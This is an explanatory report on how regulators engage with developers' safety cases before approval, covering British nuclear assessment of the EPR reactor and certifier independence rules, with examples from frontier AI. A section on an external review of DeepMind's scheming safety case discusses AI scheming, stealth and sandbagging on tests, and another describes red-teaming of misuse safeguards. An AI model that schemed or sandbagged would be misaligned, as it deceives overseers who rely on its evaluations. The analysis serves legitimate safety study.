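# Regulators' involvement in developers' safety cases before approval

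## What is a safety case, and who judges it?

A safety case uses evidence and reasoning to argue that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. The system's developer writes it, and someone else usually examines it before the system goes into service. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the format in 1965. Offshore oil and gas, railways, aviation and defence adopted it later, and some developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) now include safety cases in their own policies.

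Where a licence depends on the safety case, as in nuclear power, the regulator's staff often read early drafts, comment on them and ask for changes before deciding whether to accept the finished case. The approver is the body whose decision allows deployment, and pre-approval engagement is any exchange it has with the developer about the case before that decision. Sometimes this engagement becomes joint shaping, which means that the approver's comments change the content of the case or the design it describes. The approver must then judge an argument that is partly its own work, and it is not clear that the same people can do both jobs well.

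### The parts of a safety case

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, tells its inspectors in *Safety cases* (2026) to look for a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. A claim is an assertion that the developer must show to be true with appropriate confidence, for instance that nuclear fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. Evidence consists of facts, such as test results and calculations. An argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim.

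Suppose a developer wants to release an AI assistant and claims that its safeguards keep the assistant from giving useful help with cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an easier version, in which the developer argues that the model can't give such help even without safeguards. If tests show that it can, the developer has to argue instead that the safeguards prevent it from doing so. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an outline of that argument, which a developer could fill in for cyberattacks or another kind of misuse.

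The outline's top claim is that, given the safeguards, the expected harm from the assistant stays below some threshold. The developer narrows this claim to one type of attacker, a novice with little experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend, and has to defend that narrowing as a separate claim. For evidence, experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team (people whose job is to get round the safeguards) tries to make the assistant fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each person got the assistant to fulfil and how long it took.

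Those hours are facts about the red team. To turn them into a conclusion about attackers, the developer needs an argument, and Clymer and colleagues break it into smaller claims, among them:

- the test requests are representative of what real attackers would ask for;
- the safeguards in the test are a conservative stand-in for the ones in deployment;
- the red team's members are on average more competent than novice attackers, with competitive resources and good incentives;
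- the model behaves in the test as it will behave in use.

The developer then estimates how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of effort, and how much effort novices are willing to spend. It combines the two to estimate the risk with the assistant available, then subtracts the risk without the assistant to find how much risk the release adds.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in the case. For example, if the red team consisted of contractors who had never attacked a computer network, the timings could be accurate but have little bearing on real attackers. If someone posted a working way to bypass every safeguard on a public forum, that would directly contradict the top claim. The developer can answer the first defeater by hiring a better team and rerunning the test, and the second by repairing the safeguards, if possible.

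Either answer changes the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes it as normal for a case's structure to evolve as its writers add claims and evidence to deal with defeaters. So a reviewer who raises a good objection to a draft usually contributes to the next one, even if nobody intended it.

Developers are supposed to look for defeaters themselves. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter style of safety case, makes a documented search for them part of the case, partly to guard against confirmation bias, since the writers are trying to build support for the system. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that anyone who dismisses a defeater should record why, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. If a developer and an approver settle a doubt in a meeting before the decision and nobody records how, a later reader can't tell whether the evidence resolved it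 or the two sides just stopped pursuing it.

### Why the developer writes the case

The older way of regulating dangerous technology was to prescribe its design. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the move to safety cases back to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics argued that design rules did not encourage developers to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. A company could follow every rule without looking for risks the rules had missed. A safety case regime starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe.

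In Britain, for example, an applicant for a spaceflight launch licence must submit a safety case that identifies the major accident hazards, assesses the risks and sets out the controls, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Requirements*. The applicant must also show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking every practical measure unless the money, time or trouble required is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Once the case is accepted, the regulator holds the operator to the standards the operator wrote in it.

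Buhl and colleagues think this suits frontier AI, where the technology changes quickly and developers know far more about their systems than regulators do. They also acknowledge that reviewing an argument takes more judgement than checking a rule, so decisions may be less consistent and a weak case may sometimes pass. Outsiders may find it hard to check the reviewers' work, because cases can be long, technical and partly secret. Much therefore depends on who reviews the case. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

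Writing the case also determines who is responsible for it. In the nuclear system, the case belongs to the dutyholder, the organisation that carries the legal duties, and ONR is clear that the dutyholder remains legally responsible for making the case adequate. An inspector can comment on a draft, but this does not make the regulator a co-owner. The people involved may not see responsibility the way the law does.

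### Who can stop deployment

The developer can always decline to release its own system. In frontier AI, the developer may also make the formal decision to approve a release. For example, Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum that approves model releases at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory.

A regulator can stop deployment if the law gives it that power. Buhl and colleagues cite nuclear power, petrochemical installations and railways as industries in which a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate. They also describe a much weaker arrangement for AI, in which developers would have to send their safety cases to a regulator that could not restrict the release. Such a regulator could learn a lot and comment freely, but developers would not need its approval.

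Customers and funders have a different kind of power. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it acquires, so it can refuse to buy. That keeps the equipment out of its own service, but others may still use it. A funder can withhold money, but that stops a project only if the developer has no other source.

An auditor checks the case, or the process behind it, against a standard and reports the findings. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give regulators the task of verifying a case before approval and audit organisations the task of keeping developers accountable as versions change. An auditor can block a release only where a law, a contract or the developer's own policy requires its sign-off first.

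The independent reviewer is a person or organisation that had no part in producing the safety case and has no stake in its acceptance. The reviewer normally cannot veto approval, so their criticism affects the decision only if the approver takes it seriously.

### What independence means

People use "independent" for at least three different things, and a reviewer can have one without the others.

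Organisational independence concerns who employs the reviewer. A developer's internal safety team lacks it. Financial independence concerns who pays the reviewer. A consultancy that the developer hires is a separate organisation but may want another contract, and a regulator funded by applicants' fees raises a milder version of the same worry. Independence of judgement concerns whether the reviewer is assessing its own contribution. Even a publicly paid inspector with no financial stake loses some of it when she assesses a shutdown system that the developer redesigned at her suggestion.

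Greater independence can make reviewers less able to find flaws, because the people closest to the work are often best able to find them. Buhl and colleagues point out that an outside ethics board may have less time and less hands-on experience with a model than the internal safety team.

The inspector faces a self-review threat, the risk that people judge work leniently because they contributed to it. She may sincerely believe the redesign is sound because she has already thought it through, and for the same reason she may be slow to see what she missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as reasons to bring in outsiders when developers write their own cases. If the regulator helps shape the case, the approver could develop the same confirmation bias.

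Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the interests of those it regulates. It affects a whole institution and builds up over years, while the self-review threat can arise from a single comment on a draft. A captured regulator may approve a case without proper scrutiny even if its staff had no part in preparing it, and an inspector with no sympathy for the industry can still judge her own suggestion too leniently. Having a colleague make the final decision might deal with self-review, but would do little about capture if the whole institution favours the industry.

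Buhl and colleagues leave open whether safety cases make regulatory capture more likely than fixed rules do. Subjective review gives officials more room to do favours, and a regulator that never has to specify adequate safety practices may come to rely on industry for its knowledge of them. But lobbyists may find it easier to influence the writing of a general rule than the review of individual cases.

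### Write, review, decide

For frontier AI, Buhl and colleagues proposed three separate roles. The developer produces the safety case, an independent third party such as an auditor typically reviews it, and then a decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator, decides based on it. This arrangement is useful because the decision-maker hears from someone other than the developer.

The paper separates these roles only loosely. It allows the reviewer to be internal, and allows one actor, for example a regulator, to be both reviewer and decision-maker. Third parties can also supply evidence for the case or advise the reviewer on particular questions, and a firm that supplied evidence and then reviewed the whole case would be assessing its own work. Buhl and colleagues also suggest provisional review bodies that would start by giving advice and feedback and gain decision-making powers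 later. That is a sensible way to train a new regulator, but its first binding decisions might be on cases it had spent months advising on. The paper does not work through this difficulty, though it lists regulators' involvement during development among the subjects that need research.

### Early drafts and late ones

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most work on AI safety cases starts the process of writing, reviewing and deciding too late. Developers build a model, test it, and then justify its release by saying they could not find a serious problem. In the established industries, engineers develop the case from the start of the design and maintain it until the system is retired. The paper argues that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, and that the tests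 before release are only one step in showing this. The equivalent for AI would include decisions about what data a model learns from, made while they can still be changed.

The cyberattack example above is open to this complaint because its argument begins with an assistant that already has the dangerous ability. The complaint applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who advise developers to sketch the safety case when planning a training run. Feakins and colleagues credit them with briefly discussing these earlier steps.

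Lee and colleagues point out that engineers specify what a reactor will do before they build it, whereas developers discover many of an AI model's capabilities only after training. A complete safety case written before training would therefore be largely guesswork. But nuclear safety cases are also developed in stages. ONR expects mostly intentions, claims and principles at the early design stage, and the full arguments and evidence by the time the plant operates. Before training, an AI developer could similarly state which capabilities would be unacceptable without safeguards, how it will test for them and what result would make it stop, though it could not yet say whether the model will pass.

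What an approver can usefully do depends on when it first sees the safety case. ONR wants the case to develop in step with the design where possible, recommends early engagement on new projects, and may set hold points, where work stops until the regulator agrees that it can continue. If the approver comments on a preliminary case, the developer can still move a wall or add a second cooling system at the drawing stage. If the first draft arrives when the system is finished, the approver can ask for more tests, restrict the system's use or refuse approval, but deeper changes require expensive rework. Writing the case early makes early engagement possible, but it also creates the chance that the approver will later judge its own suggestions.

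## What do regulators do to a safety case before they approve it?

Regulators can influence a draft safety case in several ways, from explaining the rules to promising that a particular piece of evidence will be enough. Suppose the developer of the AI assistant described above tested its safeguards with contractors who had never attacked a computer network. A regulator who read the draft could do any of these things, listed by how far they reach into the case:

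- explain the rules, for instance that a test has to resemble a real attack;
- point out a gap, in this case that the contractors are less skilled than the attackers the claim is about;
- ask for evidence, such as a new test with more skilled people;
- suggest a fix, such as a second safeguard that works differently from the first;
- agree in advance what will suffice, for example by promising to accept the claim if specialists fail to beat the safeguards within a set number of hours.

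If the regulator gives only a general explanation, the developer still makes every choice in the safety case. If the regulator suggests a fix and the developer adopts it, the regulator will later judge its own idea. An advance agreement goes further, because the regulator makes part of the decision before it sees the results. The boundaries are blurry in practice, because pointing out a gap that has only one practical remedy is much the same as suggesting that remedy.

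British nuclear regulation has examples of most of these, and the regulators have published enough for a reader to trace some of them from the first objection to the accepted design.

### Early engagement

A company that wants to build a new kind of reactor in Britain can talk to the regulators before it applies for anything. ONR's *Early regulatory engagement for new nuclear projects*, which it wrote with the environmental regulators for England and Wales, describes three tiers of contact. All are voluntary, and the company pays for the regulators' time.

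Every company starts with a one-day meeting, where the regulators explain the British system and the company describes its plans. If the regulators think the company is ready, it can then attend up to ten workshops on subjects such as safety analysis or the novel features of the design. The regulators advise the company on specific parts of its design and keep a written record of any remaining concerns.

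The last tier is the preliminary design review. The company submits up to six documents on topics of its choice, preferably those that pose the greatest risk to the project. Four weeks before a document is due, the regulators hold a meeting to explain what they expect from it. They send written comments within four weeks of receiving it, and the company replies within two weeks. About two weeks later, the two sides meet to discuss any unresolved issues. The regulators point out significant gaps and advise on how to close them. The process takes about twelve weeks for each document, from the first meeting to the last.

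ONR says that a preliminary design review does not replace a formal assessment, and does not indicate that the design is ready for one or that a later application will succeed. However, the regulators end the review with a report on how confident they are that the design can meet their expectations. An investor could easily read a favourable report as a partial endorsement.

Such a report covers only the topics the company picked. Last Energy, which wants to build a small pressurised water reactor, went through a preliminary design review between February and June 2025. According to ONR, it chose three areas: its organisational plans, the environment and decommissioning, and the processes and maturity of its safety analysis. By September 2025, it was the only one of five companies in the scheme to have completed this tier.

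The regulators have also changed the purpose of a review's final meeting. ONR's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), an earlier edition of the guidance, said the purpose was to agree a plan for resolving the outstanding issues. In the current edition, the company may develop and present its own plan. The change is small, but it leaves the regulators freer to say in their later decision that the plan didn't work, because they haven't agreed to it.

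### Generic Design Assessment

Generic Design Assessment (GDA) is a formal but voluntary assessment of a reactor design that can take place before anyone applies to build the reactor on a particular site. The regulators began the first assessments in 2007. ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) states that ONR wants to influence the design while changes are still easy to make.

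The guidance describes three steps that take about four years in total. In the first year, ONR and the company agree what the assessment will cover, and the company identifies where its design or safety case falls short of British expectations. ONR spends the second year looking for fundamental problems that could rule the design out. In the last two years it examines the detailed evidence. It reads only a sample of the safety case, concentrating on the parts that matter most for safety, and may run its own calculations to check the company's.

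ONR raises questions at three levels during the assessment:

- A regulatory query asks for clarification or more information and does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong.
- A regulatory observation identifies a potential shortfall that the company must do new work to resolve.
- A regulatory issue identifies a serious shortfall that could prevent ONR from accepting the design.

The company answers an observation or an issue with a resolution plan, which describes the work it will do and how long this will take. The plan has to satisfy ONR, but the company can later choose a different way to reach an acceptable result, so the choice of remedy is formally the company's.

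ONR knows that it could get too involved. Before it agrees to assess a design, it considers whether the design is mature enough to minimise "the risk of ONR becoming part of the RP's design process". (The RP, or requesting party, is the company that asked for the assessment.) It would probably refuse to assess a new control system without the rest of the reactor, because its role is not to certify individual components. It warns companies not to treat the documents it samples as the only ones that need work. It also tells them to write the safety case for the future operator, who will be legally responsible for the plant, rather than to satisfy ONR. That must be hard in practice, because ONR asks the questions and decides the outcome.

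ONR gives the company a Design Acceptance Confirmation if it is confident that the reactor could operate safely and securely on a suitable site. It can issue an interim version if significant problems remain but it thinks the company can solve them. Construction of the parts that matter for nuclear safety cannot start until these problems, which ONR calls GDA issues, are resolved. Smaller matters become assessment findings, which ONR leaves for the future operator. If the problems are too serious, ONR issues no confirmation, and the company decides whether to do more work.

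### The EPR's control systems

The French companies EDF and AREVA put the EPR, a pressurised water reactor, through one of the first GDAs. ONR's predecessor, the Nuclear Directorate of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), ran the process, which then had four steps. The most serious dispute about the reactor's instruments concerned the systems that monitor and control the plant and shut it down when something goes wrong.

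The main protection system ran on a computer platform called Teleperm XS. If that system failed, systems on a second platform, SPPA-T2000, would protect the reactor. HSE had discussed its doubts with the designers in January and March 2009, and on 16 April it put them in a letter, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009). The letter raised a regulatory issue, so the design could fail its assessment unless the companies resolved it.

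One objection was to the reliability figures. Engineers describe the reliability of a protection system by the probability that it will fail when the plant needs it. EDF and AREVA claimed a probability of 1 in 100,000 for the main platform and 1 in 10,000 for the other. To find the chance that both would fail, they multiplied the two:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

This calculation works only if the failures are independent. HSE pointed out that the same company had originally developed both platforms and that they were extensively connected, so a single fault might disable both. It also doubted the individual figures. Nuclear standards and guidance normally limit the reliability that a designer can claim for a computer-based system to 1 in 10,000, and the claim for the main platform was ten times better. At Sizewell B, a British reactor with one computer-based protection system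 and one built from hardware, the claim for the pair had been only 1 in 10 million, even for the most frequent faults.

HSE also objected that less critical systems could send signals into the protection system that affected its operation. British practice was usually to let information travel only outwards from the protection system, so that a fault elsewhere couldn't interfere with it. The control room also had no displays or manual controls built to the highest safety class.

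The designers could not solve the problem just by claiming lower reliability. They had already tried lower figures in a sensitivity study, and the estimated risk from the reactor rose close to HSE's basic safety levels or beyond them, so they needed either much better evidence or a different design.

HSE reminded EDF and AREVA that it had previously told them a hardware backup "might be a possible way forward", and noted that Olkiluoto 3, the Finnish EPR, had one. In actions attached to the letter, HSE asked the companies to find ways of relying less on the two computer platforms and to review whether a hardware backup was reasonably practicable. HSE wanted a full response by the end of August, though it would accept a conceptual solution with a plan for the details.

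HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* records what the companies then agreed to do:

- add a non-computerised backup, with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000;
- make communication one-way, from the protection system to less critical systems, and justify any exceptions;
- provide displays and manual controls of the highest safety class;
- reduce the reliability claims to 1 in 10,000 for Teleperm XS and 1 in 100 for SPPA-T2000.

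If the three layers failed independently, the chance of losing them all would still be one in a billion (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻³). The designers could therefore claim a similar level of protection while relying far less on each computer platform. Independence was also more plausible, since a software fault can't spread to equipment that has no software. HSE's inspector wrote that the changes addressed the major concerns in principle, and let the design proceed to the next step.

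The French and Finnish regulators had found similar problems in their own assessments. That November, they and HSE declared in ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009) that the original design did not comply with the principle that safety and control systems should be independent. The same day, AREVA's *Communication from nuclear safety authorities* (2009) denied that the reactor's safety was in question and described the changes as adaptations to local standards.

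HSE closed the regulatory issue in November 2010 with some actions still outstanding, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *EPR clears UK I&C regulatory issue*. ONR, which took over HSE's nuclear work in 2011, moved the outstanding work into a GDA issue titled *Issues arising from RI02* and raised other GDA issues alongside it. According to ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), the designers still had to show that the new backup was sufficiently different from the computer systems, justify the revised reliability figures both separately and in combination, and justify the few wired links that still led into the protection system. They also had to deal with their version of SPPA-T2000 becoming obsolete.

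EDF and AREVA supplied more safety documents and proposed further modifications, and the EPR completed GDA in 2012. ONR's inspector was "broadly satisfied" that the safety case for these systems was adequate. What ONR accepted included methods for later work, such as how to check "smart" instruments that contain small computers. The detailed design did not exist yet, so ONR left some of the evidence for a later stage.

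### Did the regulator design the remedy?

EDF and AREVA, not HSE, did the engineering. The backup's automatic functions would be spread across four divisions, two of which had to agree before it acted, and its manual controls would connect directly to the switchgear. In the joint statement, the regulators left the response to the companies and accepted that designers might back up the safety systems differently in different countries.

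But HSE's suggestion carried more weight than "a possible way forward" implies. In the same letter, HSE took the Finnish backup as evidence that such a system was both reasonably practicable and necessary in a modern plant. Reasonable practicability is the legal test in Britain, so to refuse, EDF and AREVA would have had to explain why a backup on the Finnish version of the same reactor was disproportionate in Britain, or offer an equally good alternative. HSE named the defect and pointed to the type of remedy, and the companies designed the remedy itself.

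The regulator later had to judge that remedy. In the GDA issues, it questioned whether the backup was really independent and whether the new figures were justified. Outside contractors had confirmed HSE's concerns about the original design, and they later reviewed the companies' responses and the design information for the backup. They provided a useful second check, although they worked for the regulator, and HSE's inspector specified and checked their work at the earlier stage.

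In the issues it summarised, ONR did not reconsider whether a hardware backup was the right choice. It had little reason to, since Sizewell B, the Finnish EPR and a competing Westinghouse design, the AP1000, all had one. HSE had borrowed an established solution, which is easier to judge fairly than one it had invented itself. Regulators of a newer technology may have no earlier designs to borrow from, so their suggestions would depend more on their own judgement.

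### How far acceptance binds the regulator

A Design Acceptance Confirmation is not legally binding. According to ONR, it does not guarantee that an operator will get a site licence, and an operator with a licence still needs permission before starting any construction that affects nuclear safety.

With the confirmation, ONR undertakes not to assess the same aspects of the safety case again at the site stage, unless the company or the operator makes changes that affect them. This is the closest GDA comes to an advance agreement, and it is much of the reason a company would spend years on a voluntary process. But if ONR makes a mistake during GDA, perhaps about a feature it suggested, it might not look at that feature again before construction.

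The confirmation lasts for ten years. ONR will stand by its judgement during that time unless new information undermines the original assessment, in which case it will reconsider whether the confirmation is still valid. A company could therefore plan a power station around an accepted design and later have to change the design. If ONR gave up the right to change its mind, it would protect the company's investment but leave the public exposed to an early mistake. Companies get less certainty from the preliminary design review, where ONR gives advice but makes no comparable undertaking about later assessments.

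### Faster assessments

ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026) announced in May 2026 that the British nuclear regulators were working towards assessing reactor designs within two years. Under the changes described in ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, the preparatory first step of GDA will no longer count towards the two years, and companies will need a stable design and a full set of documents before each later step. They can get advice while they prepare, and again between the fundamental and detailed assessments. The regulators say that their safety standards will stay the same.

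A more finished design should need fewer changes during the formal assessment. But companies will still want to know what regulators are likely to object to, so regulators may influence more of the design beforehand, in early engagement. A short formal assessment can have the same effect elsewhere. Ireland's utilities regulator, the CRU, allows at most six months to assess a safety case and issue a permit, excluding time spent waiting for additional information, according to its *Safety Case Assessment Process Map* (2023). That leaves little time for a major redesign, so it is better for an operator to discover a serious problem in talks before submission.

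Early advice is also harder for outsiders to trace. In GDA, ONR's policy is to publish its regulatory observations, regulatory issues and assessment reports, with sensitive details removed, so outsiders can trace the EPR's backup to a suggestion in a letter. For Last Energy's preliminary design review, ONR has an executive summary on its website. If the regulators had suggested a hardware backup in a workshop and the company had added it before GDA began, the published assessment might show only a design that already had one.

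The regulators plan to replace early engagement and GDA with a single framework by spring 2027, and ONR wants to make judgements from one stage easier to reuse in later assessments. This would save work, but ONR will need to specify which judgements can be reused. If it starts to rely on conclusions from a preliminary design review, it can no longer tell companies that the review is only advice.

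## How does a reviewer who helps revise a case differ from one who only judges it?

An outside expert who read only the EPR's finished safety case might never have learned that a regulator had first suggested the hardware backup. The expert would have known different things about the reactor than HSE's inspectors did, and would have had different things at stake.

| | Reviewer who helps revise the case | Reviewer who only judges it |
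|---|---|---|
| When they see it | From early drafts, sometimes while the design can still change | Once the developer considers it finished |
| What they can see | Drafts, abandoned arguments and the people who wrote them | Whatever the developer submits or publishes |
| What they can demand | New tests or design changes, if they have power over the decision | An explanation; they can reject the case only if they have that power |
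| What they stand to lose | Credit for their own suggestions, and a working relationship | Mainly their reputation, if they miss something |
| What their signature tells an outsider | People who know the system well are satisfied, perhaps partly with their own ideas | Someone with no part in the case found no decisive flaw in what they saw |

A reviewer who helps revise a safety case usually knows more than one who only judges the finished version. She may have seen a test that the developer dropped, or heard an engineer admit that one of the figures is a guess. The reviewer who only judges the case gets a tidier document and may not know what to ask for. But she notices when the document fails to explain something, because nobody has explained it to her in a meeting. A reviewer who helped revise the case can fill the same gap from memory without realising it is there.

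If a safeguard turns out not to work, a reviewer who suggested it has to tell the developer that it spent months following bad advice. A reviewer who only judges the finished case can reject the safeguard without embarrassment. But she has a bias toward finding fault, because a published review that finds nothing wrong attracts little attention.

### Regulators, funders and auditors

A developer can argue with an inspector's comments but can't easily ignore them, because the regulator has the legal power to decide the application. The regulator usually gains nothing from the product's sales, and it will face criticism both for approving something that later kills people and for holding up something useful. Its approval lets the developer proceed, and outsiders tend to read it as a judgement that the system is safe enough.

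A funder wants the project to succeed. It has chosen the project, and may have defended that choice to its board or to a minister, so it has good reason to help repair a weak safety case and just as much reason to accept the repair. It can demand almost anything before it pays, but once it has paid, refusing to continue means writing off the money. Its signature shows that it considered the project worth supporting, and the expected benefits will have influenced that judgement along with the safety evidence.

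An auditor usually can't demand more than its standard requires. If it wants the developer to hire it again, it has a reason to be lenient, but it can lose its accreditation or reputation if it is too lenient. By signing, it certifies that the system or the developer's process met the standard at the time of the audit, which gives little assurance if the standard left out the main danger.

### Judging from outside

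*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review in which the reviewers had very little contact with Google DeepMind. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Google DeepMind clarified the intent of its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked more closely with Anthropic when reviewing that company's risk reports.

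Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both stealth (the ability to act unnoticed as well as the most skilled humans can) and situational awareness (a basic understanding of its own circumstances), so showing that the model lacked either one would be enough. DeepMind tested for each and concluded that the model fell short.

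The reviewers first tried to establish what the safety case covered. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they defined it themselves as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The case was about internal deployment, but they couldn't tell whether this meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it purely as research.

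They then questioned the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no detailed threat model behind this and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks missed a single faulty change, so the harm required no stealth. Only the CrowdStrike loss exceeds the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but that case is enough to put the claim in doubt.

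The test results were also too weak to support DeepMind's conclusion. The reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the two abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). It had also listed some defeaters itself without estimating the risk they left or explaining why that risk was acceptable. The case relied almost entirely on tests of the model, with no comparable evidence about how the company would control later changes to the model or keep its own oversight from weakening.

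The reviewers spent much of their effort reconstructing material that a developer could have supplied. DeepMind had not published a description of the complete system, a full analysis of the ways it could cause harm or an assessment of how critical it was, so the reviewers produced their own. They could only speculate about which teams used the model and what it had access to. They recommend that developers provide this kind of information, along with a log of known hazards, the details of every test and examples of failures. They also recommend that developers let trusted reviewers run tests themselves where possible.

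The reviewers say that with closer exchange, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing documents before spending more time on it. More contact might therefore have sped up the rejection without the reviewers suggesting any changes to the model. They would still have done some of the analysis themselves. They advise other reviewers to work out the possible routes to harm before reading the developer's version, so that it doesn't limit which routes they consider. They leave open how many rounds of exchange a review needs and how early reviewers should get involved.

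The team was independent of DeepMind, but it judged the case by Assurance 2.0, a method that one of its members, Robin Bloomfield, co-authored. Some of the defects it lists are departures from a particular way of structuring an argument, and a reviewer who preferred another format might not count them. The undefined terms and missing evidence would be a problem in any format. The team also applied the standard for a deployment decision, which is too harsh if DeepMind meant the paper as research.

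### Certifiers may diagnose but not prescribe

Other industries have written rules about how much a reviewer may say. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services, forbids them to provide consultancy to their clients. It defines consultancy as taking part in designing, manufacturing, installing, maintaining or distributing the thing they certify. Helping to fix a fault clearly counts as consultancy under this definition, but it's not clear that pointing one out does.

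European Accreditation's *Consultancy, and the Independence of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2020) works through the cases in between. European Accreditation is the association of the national bodies that check certifiers, and its guidance goes through sixteen activities that a certifier might want to offer. For example:

- A certifier may analyse why a product failed, but must stop at the diagnosis. Its technicians have to make a recorded commitment not to recommend solutions.
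- It may test a product that the manufacturer is still designing, provided that someone outside the assessment does the work and gives no detailed input to the design.
- It may not help choose the materials, or carry out a study that helps the manufacturer show that the product complies.
- It may publish a blank template that shows what a technical file should contain, but may not supply the contents.
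- It may write a sampling plan for a manufacturer's own quality checks, unless certification requires such a plan, because it would then be assessing its own work.

By this standard, a certifier that wrote part of a developer's safety case would be a consultant even if it never worked on the system itself. The guidance gives self-review as the reason for most of its prohibitions. It often also cites competition, because a certifier's advice could favour one manufacturer over its rivals. It warns that self-review and over-familiarity are still risks when a certifier only diagnoses problems in a client's manufacturing process.

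European Accreditation's *Question 41.1 Impartiality, Cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* quotes a sister standard, for certifiers of management systems, which applies the ban on consultancy to any part of government that acts as a certifier. That standard treats "specific advice, instructions or solutions" as consultancy. ONR is a regulator and does not work under these standards. If it did, it would have to stop advising reactor companies on how to close the gaps it finds in a preliminary design review.

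### What to achieve and how to achieve it

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a higher-risk medical device needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices. The manufacturer pays for the assessment. Notified bodies may not provide consultancy, but manufacturers want to know what to expect, so the authorities encourage the two sides to hold a "structured dialogue". The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and answers* (2025), which represents the common view of the member states' authorities, says the dialogue should focus on "what needs to be fulfilled" rather than "how to fulfill" it.

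What a notified body may discuss also depends on whether the manufacturer has applied. Before the application, the two sides can talk about fees, timetables, the documents to submit and the standards that apply. The notified body may not review clinical data, look for gaps in the file or assess a mock-up of it, because these would count as consultancy. After the manufacturer applies, the notified body can discuss whether the clinical data are sufficient and whether the manufacturer is right to rely on data from a similar device.

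The application matters because everything the notified body does after it is part of the assessment. If the manufacturer withdraws, the notified body has to inform the others through an EU database, so a manufacturer can't quietly collect criticism from one notified body and then take an improved file to another. The disadvantage is that the criticism comes late, after the manufacturer has designed the device and gathered much of its data. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, a conference speaker said that the US Food and Drug Administration can have conversations early in a product's development that would be unlawful for a notified body. ONR also offers much of its advice before a formal assessment begins.

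The law is also meant to keep individual assessors independent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), someone who used to work for a manufacturer, or advised it on devices, may not assess its products for three years after joining a notified body. Assessors' pay may not depend on the results of their assessments. The Medical Device Coordination Group thinks even a bonus for meeting general objectives could be a problem if it varies with the average result.

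BSI, one of the notified bodies, gives manufacturers examples of what they can ask. A manufacturer may describe its performance objectives and ask whether BSI thinks they are suitable, but it may not ask BSI to "tell us how we can" do something. The manufacturer has to come up with the ideas itself, though it could keep proposing approaches until BSI liked one. BSI says that the dialogue has no impact on later certification decisions. That is the right policy, but an assessor who has called an objective suitable will find it harder to reject the device for having the wrong objective.

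### Auditing accounts and rating securities

Section 201 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a firm that audits a listed company from doing certain other work for it, such as keeping its books, designing its financial information systems or valuing its assets, because the firm would then be auditing figures it had helped to produce. The firm may provide some other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. The section does not stop an auditor from pointing out errors, such as a sale recorded in the wrong year.

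The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) restricts the advice that credit rating agencies can give to issuers whose securities they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into pools and sold securities backed by the repayments. Critics said that rating agencies had advised banks on how to assemble a pool that would get the rating investors wanted, and had then rated it. In February 2009, the SEC adopted Rule 17g-5(c)(5), which, in the SEC's words, stops an agency from "rating its own work". An agency may not rate a security if the agency or an affiliate made recommendations about the issuer's structure, assets, liabilities or activities.

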